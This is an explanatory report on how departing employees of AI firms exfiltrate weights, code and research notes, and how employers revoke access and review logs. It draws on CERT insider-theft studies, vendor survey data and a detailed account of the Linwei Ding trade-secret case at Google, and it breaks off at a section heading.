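# Data theft by departing employees of AI firms, and how access is ended when they leave

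## What a departing employee can take, and the stages of leaving

Data theft by departing employees is the copying of an employer's confidential material by someone who is about to leave or has just left. The type of material greatly affects what such a person can take from an AI company and when the company can stop them. Timing also matters, because an employer often learns that someone is leaving well after that person has decided to go.

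Security specialists use *exfiltration* to mean moving an organisation's information to a place the organisation does not control, such as a personal cloud account or a USB stick. The term applies whatever the motive, so someone who backs up a work laptop to a drive at home and forgets about it has also exfiltrated data. Most of what the public knows about exfiltration from AI companies comes from court cases, such as those involving Linwei Ding at Google, Anthony Levandowski at the self-driving-car company Waymo and Xuechen Li at Elon Musk's xAI, and Apple's suit against OpenAI. A complaint in such a case gives one side's account, which readers should distinguish from what a defendant admitted or a court found.

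The problem is acute in AI because many staff move between a few rivals. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), a small group of researchers can command extraordinary pay while choosing among companies that compete for customers, invest in one another and rent from the same cloud providers. In July 2026 Google lost two prominent researchers to rivals, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. By August more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI. These companies therefore handle departures constantly, often to direct competitors, though the number of moves is not evidence of theft.

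The destination matters because a stolen technique is worth little to someone who cannot use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that a training recipe has value only for a recipient with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A rival AI lab already has these resources.

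### Four kinds of material

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the research behind it.

The second kind is source code, the programs that prepare the data, train the model and serve it to users. The third is design documents and research notes, which include architecture plans, slides, and write-ups of both failed and successful experiments. The fourth is what the employee knows.

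Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the techniques and know-how in code, documents and memory as one class of asset, which they call algorithmic insights. They describe some that fit into a few sentences of conversation and others that take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. They separate insights from weights mostly because of where each is kept. A company can keep weights on a small number of guarded servers, and an earlier RAND framework bars them from laptops at the second of its five security levels and above. Researchers could hardly work under the same rule for code and notes, which spread across laptops, shared documents and chat channels in normal work. The RAND team considers complete isolation of this material extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

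The four kinds also overlap. The same training recipe may exist as code in a repository, in an internal document and in its developers' memory, so locking the repository secures only the code.

It is not obvious which kind a company should most fear losing. Weights give the taker one working model immediately, while a better training method can be used for every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are therefore more strategically valuable than any single set of weights. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Code and notes are probably more useful than weights to someone moving to a rival lab that has its own models.

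### How long the copying takes

Model weights are much larger than anything else a departing employee could take. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, would fill 1 terabyte. That is 8 trillion bits, which would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to transfer at 100 megabits per second.

These figures are realistic. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a deployment guide for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a trillion parameters in an 8-bit format, or one byte each. File size does not always grow in proportion to the parameter count, however. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter. Moonshot publishes both sets of weights, so they serve here only to show scale.

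For comparison, the table uses illustrative sizes of 50 megabytes for a folder of design documents and 2 megabytes for a training pipeline (50,000 lines of code at 40 bytes a line). The last column shows the same transfers over a connection that the employer has throttled to 250 kilobits per second.

| Material | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 250 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
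| Kimi K3 weights | 1.56 terabytes | 35 hours | 19 months |
| Weights, trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 1 year |
| Folder of design documents | 50 megabytes | 4 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Pipeline of 50,000 lines of code | 2 megabytes | under 1 second | about 1 minute |

Some developers already use throttling of this kind to protect weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary limits on how fast data can flow out of the environments that hold the company's weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard aimed at the strongest state attackers, calls for hardware that enforces the cap, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the attempt. Such limits work because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce,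 points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes.

Ten gigabytes would hold one per cent of the trillion-parameter model or 200 of the document folders. The SL5 standard states that its cap assumes the protected model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where that assumption fails. It fails completely for documents and code, so any limit that lets people do their work will also let a folder of notes through.

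Size alone does not protect weights either. The 22-hour figure assumes a slower connection; at 10 gigabits per second the same file transfers in about 13 minutes, and it fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Weights are defensible when the file is large and the employer has left open only low-capacity channels that cannot easily carry it.

### What a person remembers

No access control removes what a person remembers. After an employer closes every account, an engineer still knows which architecture worked and which experiments failed after months of work.

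Some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to remember. Participants in a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Departing employees may not realise that something they know belongs to their former employer. To address this risk, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, screening during the departure process and clear warnings about the consequences of unauthorised sharing. Agreements and warnings work only to the extent that the person is willing to comply or fears a lawsuit.

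The 20 experts whom RAND consulted judged that even amateur attackers with a budget of up to $1,000 could feasibly exploit the risk from former employees. Their rating describes how easy this would be, and is little evidence of how often departing staff take anything.

However, hardly anyone can reproduce from memory a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines or the exact settings from a year of experiments. A person who wants those has to copy them, and software can log copying and sometimes block it.

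### The controls and the legal term

*Offboarding* is the set of steps an employer takes when someone leaves. In the version Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, the employer promptly ends all digital and physical access, recovers company devices and storage media, gets confirmation that the leaver has returned or deleted data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations. Employers often put the confirmation in writing as a *termination certificate*, a signed statement, based on the leaver's word, that they have returned or deleted all company material.

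*Access revocation* means ending every way a person can reach the organisation's systems. Even after the main account is disabled, a browser session may still be open, a programming key may still work, and a phone may still hold synchronised files. Access that still works after the person's right to it has ended is called *residual access*.

*Data loss prevention*, or DLP, is software that logs, flags or blocks transfers of sensitive data out of an organisation. A typical rule might block uploads of files labelled "restricted" to a personal storage account, or allow them and alert the security team. DLP covers only the channels it monitors, so it would miss a phone photograph of a screen. The RAND framework introduces structured offboarding at its second security level but DLP only at the third, the first level meant to withstand insiders. A company that met only the second level could therefore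 follow a structured offboarding process and still have no DLP record of what the leaver had moved in the preceding months.

That gap matters for the *exit review*, in which an employer responds to a departure by examining the person's past file transfers, devices and accounts. The reviewer searches the logs back to some date before the resignation, and the period searched is called the *look-back window*. The review will not find a transfer that happened before the window or that no system logged.

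A *trade secret* is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Weights, code and unpublished research notes can all qualify, but a method described in a published paper cannot. Legal protection depends partly on a company's access controls, since a company that let everyone copy everything would struggle to show that it took reasonable measures. AI companies often rely on trade secret law. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute this to fierce competition for engineers and the relative scarcity of other intellectual property protection for AI technology.

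### Four stages of leaving

*Notice* is when an employee tells the employer they are leaving, and the notice period runs from then until the last day. Notice and the last day divide a departure into four stages.

| Stage | When it runs | Controls that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Before notice | Until the employee announces the departure | Controls that apply to all staff: access limits, DLP, caps on outbound data |
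| Notice period | From notice to the last day | Restricted access or garden leave; exit review; DLP with closer attention to the leaver |
| Last day | The final day of employment | Access revocation; recovery of devices; termination certificate; exit review, if still open |
| After departure | From the end of employment onward | Removal of residual access; late exit review; legal action |

Before giving notice, an employee may already plan to leave, but the employer has no particular reason to watch them more than anyone else. xAI, for example, alleges that Li took its secrets shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI, the reporter Blake Brittain wrote in August 2025. Only controls that apply to everyone all the time can stop copying at this stage. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule strict enough to catch a future leaver also interrupts colleagues who have no plans to leave.

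Once an employee gives notice, the employer can reasonably narrow their access to what a handover requires, or put them on *garden leave*, a paid notice period in which the employee does no work and has no access but may not yet start another job. The employer can also begin an exit review, the only control in the table that can uncover what happened before notice. The review cannot undo earlier copying, but if the company finds a copy while the person is still an employee, it can at least ask for the files before the new job begins. If someone resigns and leaves the same afternoon, all of this work has to be done that day.

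The main task on the last day is revoking access, and the order matters. If the employee hands in a laptop at 10 a.m. but their accounts stay open until midnight, another device may still connect during those fourteen hours.

After an employee leaves, revocation helps only by closing access that the company missed earlier, before the former employee uses it. An exit review can still find old transfers, and the company can still go to court. But the company's access controls cannot reach a file on a former employee's home computer, and the company may need the person's cooperation or a court order even to learn that the file is there.

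## When insiders take material: the data

How far back an exit review needs to search depends on when leavers copy material, and the usual claim is that most do so in their last month. Almost all the research behind that claim comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected cases of crime by insiders (current or former employees, contractors and business partners) since the early 2000s. CERT is fairly cautious in its reports about what a few dozen court cases can show, but most of the vendors and trade magazines that repeat its numbers are less careful.

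### The CERT cases

CERT's researchers built their database from court records, press reports and, for some cases, investigators' notes and interviews. They classed a case as theft of intellectual property when an insider deliberately took confidential or proprietary information, such as source code, product designs, price lists or customer records.

*Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) covers 35 such cases. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011), the source of most of the popular figures, covers 48. Cases qualified only if the crime was committed and prosecuted in the United States and the researchers had enough information to understand it.

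In 27 of the 48 cases (56%), the insider stole material within a month of leaving. In 14 cases (29%), the theft had started more than a month before the insider left. At the time of the theft, 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing company. This helps explain the timing, since people with a signed offer know they are leaving and have a use for the material.

The researchers sorted the cases into two types. The 27 "Entitled Independents" acted mostly alone, often took work they felt was theirs, and planned little. The 21 "Ambitious Leader" cases involved someone who recruited others, or an outside interest such as a foreign company, and the thefts served a larger plan. The theft began more than a month before departure in only 19% of the first type, compared with 43% of the second, so a one-month window is more likely to miss the start of thefts that serve a larger plan.

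It is not entirely clear what date the month is measured from. Moore and colleagues describe the same 56% as theft within a month of *resignation* in one place and within a month of *departure* in another. For someone who gives two weeks' notice, these dates are two weeks apart, but with a three-month notice period the two windows might not overlap. The security firm Cyderes has since interpreted CERT's finding as a 60-day window, from 30 days before the person leaves to 30 days after.

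The 2011 paper also warns that its findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases of the same kind. It offers the percentages as hypotheses for others to test.

### Channels, and the other CERT reports

A companion study, *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011), examined how insiders got the material out. It covers 50 of the 64 intellectual property cases then in the database, chosen as the most likely to have left traces that monitoring software could detect. Work email and removable media each featured in 30% of the cases, and remote access to the network in 28%. Ten insiders carried material out on laptops. Only three used outbound transfers such as web uploads, and four took physical items such as printed documents, though the selection excluded most purely physical thefts.

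Of the insiders who used email to take material, 47% also took material another way, most often on a laptop. An employer that stopped searching after finding a suspicious email would miss the other material in roughly half of these cases.

Hanley and colleagues also wrote that most insiders steal within 30 days of leaving. They cite CERT's earlier modelling for the claim and report no timing count for their own 50 cases, so their statement is not a second confirmation of the rule.

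Later in 2011 the database held 86 cases of this kind. Hanley and Montelibano (2011), in *Insider Threat Control*, wrote more cautiously that "many" of the insiders took "at least some" of the information in the last 30 days, and gave no percentage. They still used the finding to build a working search of email logs for security software, with a 30-day limit.

In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) examined 29 cases in which a foreign company or government benefited from the theft. Most of these insiders also stole shortly before resigning or taking another position. One exception was a senior research engineer who sold his employer's trade secrets to a foreign organisation for more than five years and received over $150,000. The employer found out only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for that organisation.

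These studies all draw on the same growing database, so many of the same people presumably appear in several of them. Their agreement about the last month is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

### The 2013 test of the review window

CERT later studied how long the review window should be. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) asked what share of thefts an employer could catch by closely reviewing only a short period before departure.

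The database by then held 93 cases of intellectual property theft, but only 26 were usable. The researchers needed cases in which the insider took the material before leaving and the theft was discovered afterward. That requirement, along with gaps in the case files, ruled out 45 cases, and another 22 lacked exact dates.

For each of the 26 they measured the number of days between the insider's *last* known theft and the day the person left. They then looked for a standard mathematical curve to describe these gaps, and the best match was a geometric distribution. Counting back from the day of departure, this curve gives each day the same chance, about 2%, of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The share of last thefts inside a window of *n* days is then

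1 − (1 − 0.02049)ⁿ

The researchers drew 1,000 artificial data sets from the curve and based their results on them. A review of the last 60 days would cover about 70% of last thefts, and one of the last three weeks would cover slightly more than 30%. Extending the review beyond about 130 days added very little.

The paper does not report a figure for 30 days, but the formula gives about 46%. On this model, the well-known 30-day window would miss slightly more than half of the last thefts.

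The curve fitted the data badly, so this is not quite a refutation. If the real gaps had followed the curve, a mismatch this large would have turned up less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). The authors acknowledged this but argued that the curve was still a better guide than 26 raw data points. They also said it tended to give a longer window than the raw data, so the actual thefts may have clustered closer to departure. But their conclusion presents the 70% figure, which describes simulated insiders, as what real insiders did.

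Even a review that covers the time of a theft may miss it. Moore and colleagues write in their abstract that employers can catch approximately 70% of thieves by reviewing the last two months. This assumes that the reviewer can tell a theft from ordinary work, a question they explicitly left for later research. The 60-day result is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of thieves a reviewer could catch.

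### How a year of copying becomes a 30-day case

Suppose an engineer copies design documents to a personal account once a week for a year, and makes the last copy five days before leaving. The 2011 study would count this engineer among those who stole within a month of leaving. The 2013 study would record a gap of five days. Both would be correct, but an exit review limited to the last 30 days would find only four or five of the roughly fifty transfers.

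In CERT's 21 Ambitious Leader cases, 13 insiders (62%) stole within a month of resigning and 9 (43%) had started more than a month before departure. Those counts add up to 22, so at least one insider did both. The overlap could be much larger, but it can't be determined from the published totals. At least eight of the full 48 cases fall in neither group, perhaps because the dates were unknown or because the person stole after leaving, as about a quarter of the insiders were no longer current employees when they acted.

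One insider in the 2011 study sent documents to a foreign company for almost two years before she resigned. In what appears to be the same case, she asked for a special project that gave her access to more sensitive material, then left the country weeks later with a company laptop and many more documents. A count of insiders who took material near the end of their employment would include both her and someone who panicked and copied one folder.

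The 2013 paper measures only the last theft because it assumes that the main harm comes after departure, when the material reaches a competitor. On that assumption, an employer who finds any theft before the person leaves can still step in. If the person has been sending material to the competitor all along, finding the last transfer comes too late for most of the files.

### Where the popular figures come from

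Three claims about timing circulate widely, and they are easy to confuse because they reuse the same few numbers.

The claim that over half of insiders who steal intellectual property do so within 30 days of leaving comes from a 2011 CERT paper covering 48 cases, but sources that repeat it tend to omit the sample size. Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job* says more than half steal within a month of leaving, without giving the number of cases. *The Definitive Guide to Preventing Departing Employee Data Theft*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, goes further and puts 56% of "insider theft" in the last 30 days, with 78% "in broad daylight". Both numbers appear in CERT's paper, where the 78% is the share of thefts committed during working hours, among those where the researchers knew the time. The paper also reports that the 56% falls to 9% across all the insider crimes in CERT's database,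 which include fraud and sabotage.

No CERT result matches the claim "70% within 30 days of announcing". CERT's 70% figure is for the 60 days before departure. The claim may combine the 70% from 2013 with the 30 days from 2011, but this is a guess. Writers should not use the figure until a study is found that supports it.

The third version, "70% in the 90 days before announcing", appears without a source in *Your Employees are Taking Your Data*, an Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece dated 10 October 2019. The magazine lists its writer, Richard Agnew, as a vice president of Code42, a company that sells software for detecting data loss. Other vendors have since cited the piece. Joseph's *Employee Offboarding*, a page from the monitoring company CurrentWare, quotes the claim and credits Agnew.

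The claim might still be true. CERT's windows end on the last day of work, so they include the notice period, whereas Agnew's window ends when the employee announces they are leaving. If 70% of theft happened before the announcement, a control that starts at notice would come too late for most of it.

Even accounts close to the original research report its figures imprecisely. Dawn Cappelli, who founded CERT's insider threat centre and co-wrote the 2011 study, later gave a podcast interview, which SC Magazine summarises in *Insider threats and how to spot them*. The summary attributes to her a figure of 85% and a period of "30 to 90 days" but names no study, and its wording makes the figure seem to describe when thieves leave rather than when they steal.

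### How many leavers take something

The CERT studies examined only people who stole, so they cannot show what share of leavers steal. Even if 56% of thieves act in their last month, the share of leavers who steal could be 1% or 50%. Nearly all the available estimates of that share come from companies that sell monitoring software, which have a commercial interest in a high figure.

Some of these companies run surveys. BetaNews' *Businesses have a one-in-three chance of losing IP when an employee quits* covers a Code42 survey that put the chance at 37%. Two law firms, Scarinci Hollenbeck and Winston & Strawn, in *Code42 Report Finds Companies Are Not Sufficiently Combatting Risk* (2020), summarised two earlier Code42 surveys that asked respondents about their own behaviour. Other vendors count events in their customers' logs. Dissent's *The Great Resignation linked to a great data theft*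 (2022) relays figures from Cyberhaven, and Netskope's *Insider Threats Packing Their Bags With Corporate Data* reports on staff the company labels "flight risks".

| Vendor figure | Who it covers | What counts as taking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code42 survey (BetaNews) | Businesses | Loss of intellectual property when an employee quits | 37% chance |
| Code42 survey, 2018 (Scarinci Hollenbeck) | Chief executives | Admitting to having taken valuable intellectual property from a former employer | 72% |
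| Code42 survey, 2019 (Winston & Strawn) | Security leaders and business decision-makers | Admitting to having taken data from a past employer | 63% |
| Cyberhaven logs, 2022 (Dissent) | All workers, leaving or not | At least one exfiltration incident in six months | 9.4% |
| Netskope logs (Netskope) | "Flight risk" employees | Moving any data to a personal cloud application | 15% |
| Netskope logs (Netskope) | "Flight risk" employees | Moving data in breach of company policy | 2% |

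DTEX, another vendor, put the share of leavers who take material at 12% in 2022.

Differences in definition probably explain most of the spread from 2% to 72%. An admission of ever having taken data covers a whole career and could include a presentation someone kept as a work sample. The two Netskope rows cover the same employees, and only about one in seven of those who moved data to a personal cloud application broke a rule. Netskope counted only transfers through cloud applications, which leaves out USB sticks and printouts, so 2% is probably too low for all channels combined.

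The 37% figure deserves the least weight as a measurement. According to Newsday, the same Code42 report found that 71% of companies do not know what, or how much, sensitive data their departing employees take to other companies. Without that information, respondents can hardly estimate the probability of loss reliably, though the figure may fairly reflect how worried they were.

Agnew's opinion piece states that as many as 72% of departing employees admit to taking company data. This figure may come from the 2018 survey, because Code42 had reported the same percentage a year earlier for chief executives, who are not typical of departing employees. The match could be a coincidence, and the piece cites nothing that would settle the question.

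The share of leavers who knowingly break their employer's rules by taking material seems more plausibly between a few per cent and DTEX's 12% than a third. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell software, calls malicious insider activity "relatively rare", but it gives no figure and is referring to all insiders, not just leavers. The dated vendor figures are all from 2022 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the movement of staff between AI labs in 2025 and 2026 changed how often leavers take material.

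### What the vendor logs add on timing

The logs are more useful on timing because they include people who were not prosecuted. Cyberhaven's sample covered 1.4 million workers and 360,000 incidents, and the company found 83.1% more incidents than normal in the two weeks before people resigned. Barker's news story *The Great Resignation linked to a great data theft*, which Dissent reposted, includes Cyberhaven's explanation that employees at this point know they are leaving but their employer does not.

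Even with an 83.1% increase in the two weeks before notice, most of the copying could happen earlier. If incidents ran at the normal rate for the first 24 of the 26 weeks before notice and 83.1% above it in the last two, those last two weeks would contain about 13% of all the incidents. Many of the earlier incidents might be routine and harmless, though.

Netskope found a much sharper concentration near departure. The 2% who broke policy moved 49% of the files in their last 14 days of employment, 74% in the last 28 and 94% in the last 91. These figures come from the cloud era and support the 30-day rule more closely than any of the other timing data. But they count files, not people, so one person who uploads 10,000 files on the last day outweighs a hundred people who each took 20 carefully chosen documents months earlier. The number of files is also a poor measure of the loss for an AI company,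 whose most valuable secret might be a few pages long.

FTI Consulting's *IP Theft in the Cloud Era* cites a Cyberhaven report that put the first measurable signs of exfiltration much earlier, at 200 days before departure. FTI explains that the activity often begins with reconnaissance, such as looking through directories for valuable files, or with a trial copy. This is compatible with a spike in the last two weeks, since the activity can begin months before it becomes most frequent.

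Code42 has also published log data from more than 700,000 devices. ITPro's *"Great resignation" sparks concern over insider data leaks* reports that the company saw 61% more "exposure events" in the second quarter of 2021 than in the first, and linked the rise to resignations. This link is a correlation across a whole customer base in a period when many people were changing jobs. The data don't show when anyone copied material relative to their own departure, and an exposure event is not necessarily theft.

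### Why the samples lean towards the last month

CERT could study only insiders who were caught. InformIT's extract from *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* notes that no system administrator appears in the database as a thief of intellectual property, but acknowledges that some may be stealing it undetected. The same caution applies to early copying. Hanley and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without police involvement or legal action. Such events rarely become public, so CERT could rarely record them.

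Theft is probably also easier to detect near the end of employment. Agnew writes that, in his experience, many organisations begin to monitor an employee's use of data only after the person has given notice or gone on probation. He has a product to sell, but the claim is believable, and it could greatly affect the statistics. Suppose 100 leavers copied something, half of them in their last month and half earlier. If employers discover 60% of the late copying and 20% of the early copying, they will know of 30 late cases and 10 early ones. Their records will show 75% of thefts in the last month, when the true share is 50%. A firm that then reviews only the last month will skew its records further.

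CERT's data partly weaken this argument. In the cases where the 2011 study could identify who discovered the theft, it was a non-technical employee 72% of the time. Many thefts came to light through customers, co-workers or the sudden appearance of a competing business. In one case, former colleagues saw the insider at a trade show demonstrating a slightly altered version of their own product. Uneven monitoring cannot explain these discoveries. But discovery of this kind is also skewed towards people who left for a rival and used the material openly, and misses anyone who took files years ago and used them quietly.

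Another problem is that the cases are old. In the 50-case study, the insiders who used removable media most often used writable CDs, though thumb drives and external disks took over from 2005. Today an engineer can synchronise a work folder to a personal account for months without carrying anything out of the building. It is hard to know whether this leads people to start copying earlier. Cloud storage makes it easier to copy material gradually, but it also makes a large last-minute copy quicker, and the Netskope data suggest that many people still wait until just before they leave.

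None of these studies reports on AI companies separately. The closest figures are that 31% of the 48 cases involved software or source code, and 54% of the 50 came from information technology and telecommunications. There are too few well-documented AI cases to calculate useful percentages, and in at least one, Linwei Ding's at Google, the copying began long before any notice. The last month is probably still the most likely single month for a leaver to copy something, which is a good reason to search it first, but the data give an employer much less reason to search only that month.

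## Copying long before notice: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents to a personal account 19 months before he resigned. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The trial judge upheld those convictions, and Ding is appealing.

Most of the exact dates come from prosecutors' allegations in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), filed a year before the trial. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, but it did not have to rule on every date and conversation in the indictment. The account of what Ding told a Google investigator, for instance, is still the prosecution's. His lawyers mostly disputed whether the documents were trade secrets and what he meant to do with them, and much less whether he had copied them.

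### Two undisclosed jobs

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Google buys from another company, work efficiently for machine learning. But his permissions also let him open confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software generally, including the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs itself.

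He made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and uploaded more files periodically until 2 May 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he also began looking for work in China in May 2022. On 13 June 2022, he began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage Chinese company. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Unlike most of the insiders in CERT's 2011 study, Ding had apparently only begun to look for another job when he started copying.

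Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and from about December he joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By 30 May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build software that coordinates large numbers of AI chips, which is close to his work at Google. Prosecutors allege that he never told Google about either company, although his employment agreement barred outside work directly related to Google's business.

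Zhisuan then won a place in the start-up programme run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. On 20 November 2023 Ding signed 7% of the company over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital, and on 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors on stage in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter sat in on the trial, describes the event as the highlight of MiraclePlus's twice-yearly incubator camp. On 29 November Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that cited the team's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

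By then Ding had been building a second career for about a year and a half, but as far as Google knew, he had no plans to leave.

### What he took

Published totals differ, partly because they count different things. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 files in the main series of uploads, and the superseding indictment raised this to more than 1,000. The government's final figure was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's report on the opening statements, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), gives "14,000 files", almost certainly a mistake for 14,000 pages.

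Prosecutors claimed only 105 of the documents, about 8%, as trade secrets. The Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives a figure of "more than two thousand pages", which probably refers to those 105 documents.

The superseding indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs, two concern Google's GPU machines and the software that runs them, and two concern a network card Google designed for moving data quickly between machines. All seven consist of specifications and design documents, and prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights. The total amount of data was therefore small. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes, which would take about two minutes to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Ding copied the files over 346 days, averaging about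 25 documents a week.

### December 2023

On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google detected this upload. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed what Google called a self-deletion affidavit, which stated that he had searched all his devices and accounts for non-public Google information and permanently deleted every copy.

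The first account still held more than 1,000 confidential files. Ding mentioned neither those nor the two companies.

Ding later downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's press release on the verdict. He resigned on 26 December, so the download can't have happened before 13 December, at least five days after he signed the statement. Google's workplace monitoring had little chance of catching it, because the files were already outside the company's control. They were in an account on Google's own cloud service, but it was Ding's private account, and the FBI needed a warrant to search it.

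On 14 December Ding booked a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. On 26 December he emailed his manager to resign, and gave 5 January as his last day.

Three days later, on or about 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at the Beijing event as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, remotely locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

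Investigators also reviewed footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed another employee scanning his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. Bloomberg's account of the trial identifies this person as one of Ding's former interns. Google's investigator interviewed Ding on 8 December, so if the indictment is right, the investigator accepted his assurances on a day when he was in China and badge records showed him at his office. It is not clear whether the investigator knew where he was.

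Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

| Date | Event | Relative to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | 584 days before |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload of the main series | 238 days before |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitch in Beijing | 32 days before |
| 2 December 2023 | Upload that Google detected | 24 days before |
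| 8 December 2023 | Interview and signed deletion statement | 18 days before |
| 13 December 2023 or later | Download to a personal computer | 13 days before, at most |
| 26 December 2023 | Notice | 0 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google suspends access and searches the full history | 3 days after |
| 4 January 2024 | Google recovers the laptop and phone | 9 days after |

Ding's case shows the problem with counting thefts by their last date. A search of the 30 days before he gave notice would have found only the upload of 2 December, which Google already knew about. A search would have needed to go back 238 days to find even the last file of the main series, and 584 days to find all of it.

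The table counts from the date Ding gave notice because accounts differ on when his employment ended. Ding gave 5 January as his last day, but Bloomberg, covering the opening statements, reported that Google terminated him at the end of December.

### Google's controls, and why they missed the first year

According to the superseding indictment, Google had considerable security in place. It ran a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers, and it logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Every device had to identify itself to the network, and every employee had to log in with two-factor authentication. Google gave access to the trade secrets only to employees whose duties related to them.

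If someone badged into a building while their account connected from an internet address in another location, the system also generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted the security team. Employees who travelled to China, North Korea or Iran automatically lost some of their network access.

Prosecutors had a reason to describe Google's controls favourably, since they had to prove that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. But even as prosecutors described them, most of the controls guard against outsiders using stolen accounts or employees opening files they aren't permitted to read. Ding used his own account and work laptop, and he had permission to read the documents.

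Data loss prevention should have caught him. Prosecutors say he avoided immediate detection by copying the documents' contents into new files and uploading those instead of the originals. Monitoring that detects a protected file may miss the same text in a different file. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the prosecution, and Google has an interest in an account in which an employee outwitted its system.

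The location check had little to detect for most of the period, since an engineer who uploads files from his usual desk creates no mismatch. If Ding connected to Google's network from China on any of the three days of false badge scans, the scans should have made an alert more likely, but the indictment mentions none. It also gives no dates for individual uploads in the main series, so it is impossible to tell whether the travel restrictions slowed him during his five months in China. The restrictions did not prevent the upload of 2 December, and prosecutors don't explain why Google detected that one after missing the others.

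Google found the whole main series of uploads once it searched Ding's history, so its systems had recorded the transfers at the time, but nobody had recognised them as a problem. That failure is fairly easy to excuse for the first year and a half, because Google has a huge workforce and an analyst would have needed some reason to pick out one engineer's uploads of 25 documents a week.

By 8 December Google had reason to search Ding's full history, because it knew he had moved company files to a personal account. It was concerned enough to interview him and have him sign a statement, but the indictment describes no search of his full history until 29 December. In those three weeks he downloaded the files to his own computer, booked his flight and resigned.

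Google took Ding's word about what he held, even though it had logs it could have used to check. This looks like the most avoidable mistake in the case. His explanation was an ordinary one, though, and many employees move work files to personal accounts for harmless reasons. Investigators who treated every case as espionage would soon run out of time.

Ding's resignation should have raised the question again, because he had told an investigator 18 days earlier that he was not leaving. The indictment places Google's search after the news of his Beijing pitch and doesn't connect it to the resignation. A routine exit review might have found the same uploads before 5 January. But Google acted within three days of his resignation on 26 December, so the record doesn't show what would have happened without the news from Beijing.

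That news was about an event held in front of investors 35 days earlier. As in many of the CERT cases, the theft was discovered because the insider had appeared in public.

### The argument that these were not trade secrets

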